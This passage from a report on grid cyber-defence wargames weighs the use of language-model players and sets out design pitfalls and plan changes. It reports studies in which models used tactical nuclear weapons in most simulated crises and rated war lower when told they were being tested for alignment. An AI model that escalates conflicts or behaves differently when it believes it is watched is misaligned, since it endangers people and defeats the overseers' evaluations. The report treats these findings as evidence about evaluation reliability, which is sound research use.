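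Models can also show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison covering 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Some of those effects may be real but too small for the original experiments to detect. Even so, if simulated players escalate more under the automatic plan, that alone is weak evidence that people would.

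A model can play a rival competently without behaving as the real rival would. In November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives in an Arctic crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that it combined military, legal and economic pressure coherently and divided the allies over how to respond. Experts on Russia found it too measured. It never made a nuclear threat, partly because its instructions penalised escalation. In a wargame about the grid, such a cautious rival could make an automatic counterstrike look safer than it is.

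Other models have not been cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They attribute this to training text that contains far more about coercion than about calming a crisis.

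A model's instructions may affect escalation as much as its training. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. But each version was run only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so the two studies can't settle where the escalation comes from.

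Telling a model that it is being tested can change its choices. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from about 21 to 7. Organisers who tell a model that it is in a safety test may therefore see unusually peaceful play.

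Running more games with the same model doesn't remove its bias. A thousand games would estimate the model's escalation rate to within about three percentage points, but the rate among people could be thirty points higher or lower. The organisers should try several models, wordings and goals for the rival. If the plan that appears safest changes with the wording, they can't tell from the simulations which plan is safest.

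They can also correct the simulations with human games, a method that Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = rate in many simulated games + (human rate − simulated rate in the matched games)

Suppose models escalate in 45% of 1,000 games under the automatic plan. The organisers also run 20 human games and simulate each one with the same injects and player backgrounds. People escalate in 30% of these games and the models in 50%, a gap of 20 points, so the corrected rate is 45% − 20 points = 25%. This simple correction gives a more precise estimate than the human games alone only if the models predict fairly well which human games will escalate. If the human and simulated results vary equally, the correlation between them has to exceed about 0.5.

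Matlin (2026) goes further in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, arguing that crisis planners should not use the results of any wargame that uses language models unless the game has an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that it is safe to rely on. One concern is that a model's output can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. The grid organisers can reduce this danger by using fixed rules and human umpires to decide the outcomes.

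Models are most useful here for jobs that don't require them to act like people. They can draft injects and search the automatic rules for loopholes, which engineers can check on the copy of the network. If the real plan gives an AI agent a role, that agent should play in the human games with the powers the plan gives it. Matlin considers this kind of stress test the proper use of open-ended wargames today.

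### How games mislead

Organisers can accidentally write rules that decide the result in advance. Curry's capability cards, for example, include the risk of escalation. Suppose the card for the rented servers gives a 10% chance of retaliation, and the software strikes in every game under the automatic plan while ministers strike in half the games under the mixed plan. The automatic plan will then produce about twice as much retaliation because the organisers fixed the chance of retaliation for each strike. The opposing team should decide whether to retaliate.

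The mix of injects can also decide the result. Automatic containment looks bad in a game with three false alarms and one real attack, and good if those numbers are reversed. The organisers should report results for each inject separately so that the operator can weight them by how often its own alarms turn out to be real.

Players face no real consequences, which is useful for learning but may make them reckless. League and Dawson also find that games push people towards action. Players who have set aside a day for the game may not want to spend it waiting, for example for a hosting company to call back. Organisers can make waiting an explicit option and warn players that a mock inquiry will question them the next morning. The inquiry won't reproduce the fear of causing a war, but it gives players a reason to think about how they would justify a strike.

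Changing the speed of game time can favour either automatic or human-approved responses. If the organisers squeeze twelve hours into one, a five-minute discussion takes an hour of game time, which makes human approval look hopeless. Slowing the attack has the opposite effect. Crabtree and Orr slowed the attack and increased the number of alerts in each successive game so that players could finish within an hour. That was reasonable for trying out a new game, but in a comparison of plans it would favour whichever plan the later groups used.

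Sponsors often hope for a particular result. A company that sells automatic defences would like to see human approval fail in the game, and a ministry that wants power over foreign servers would like to see containment fail. The organisers should publish the scoring rules before the first game, have someone independent choose the opposing team, and report every game. League and Dawson write that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed lacked adequate baselines or tests of statistical significance, so the sponsor should ask to see both.

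Players can also learn a false lesson from a well-run game. Curry found that some players imagined cyber weapons could sit in a warehouse for years, ready for use, and that players were too optimistic about how fast a state could develop new ones in wartime. In the debrief, the organisers should tell the ministers that the card gave them access to the rented servers, and that the real military might need weeks to get that access.

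### What the results should change

| Result | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Engineers often respond after the attacker has the administrator's password | Automate the isolation of office computers, or put a second person on the night shift |
| The software isolates the computers that the contractor is wiping | Require a second kind of evidence, and make contractors register work before they start |
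| Engineers approve nearly every false alarm | Reduce the number of requests or improve the evidence, and don't count the approval as a safeguard until a new test shows that it works |
| A counterstrike hits the hospital or the state on the false trail | Take away the software's ability to strike; if a minister approved the strike, tighten the evidence clause |
| The opposing team uses up the cap on isolations | Set separate caps for each site and wake an engineer sooner |
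| Nobody acts when the telephone link fails, or someone exceeds their authority | Name a deputy, add a second link and rewrite the clause that people misunderstood |
| The rival misreads a limited action as preparation for war | Prepare a message to send with the action, or drop the action |
| The plans show no clear difference in escalation | Keep the stricter limits on counterstrikes, because too few games can hide a large difference |

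One bad result should be enough to justify fixing a specific flaw, but not to rank the plans. If the hospital's server goes down in one game, the operator can change the rule without running 39 more games.

After each change, the organisers should replay the inject that exposed the problem, with new players. They should also rerun the other injects, because a fix for one can worsen the response to another. For instance, requiring a second kind of evidence might prevent the contractor's false alarm but delay containment of the real attack by ten minutes.

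The tests on the copy are easy enough to repeat every 90 days, when the authority to isolate computers expires, and whenever someone changes the detectors, thresholds or network layout. The government could run the full decision game once a year, and should also repeat it after a real attack, when new ministers take office, or when attackers become much faster. Keeping some injects the same makes the results comparable from year to year, and changing the rest stops players from learning the script.
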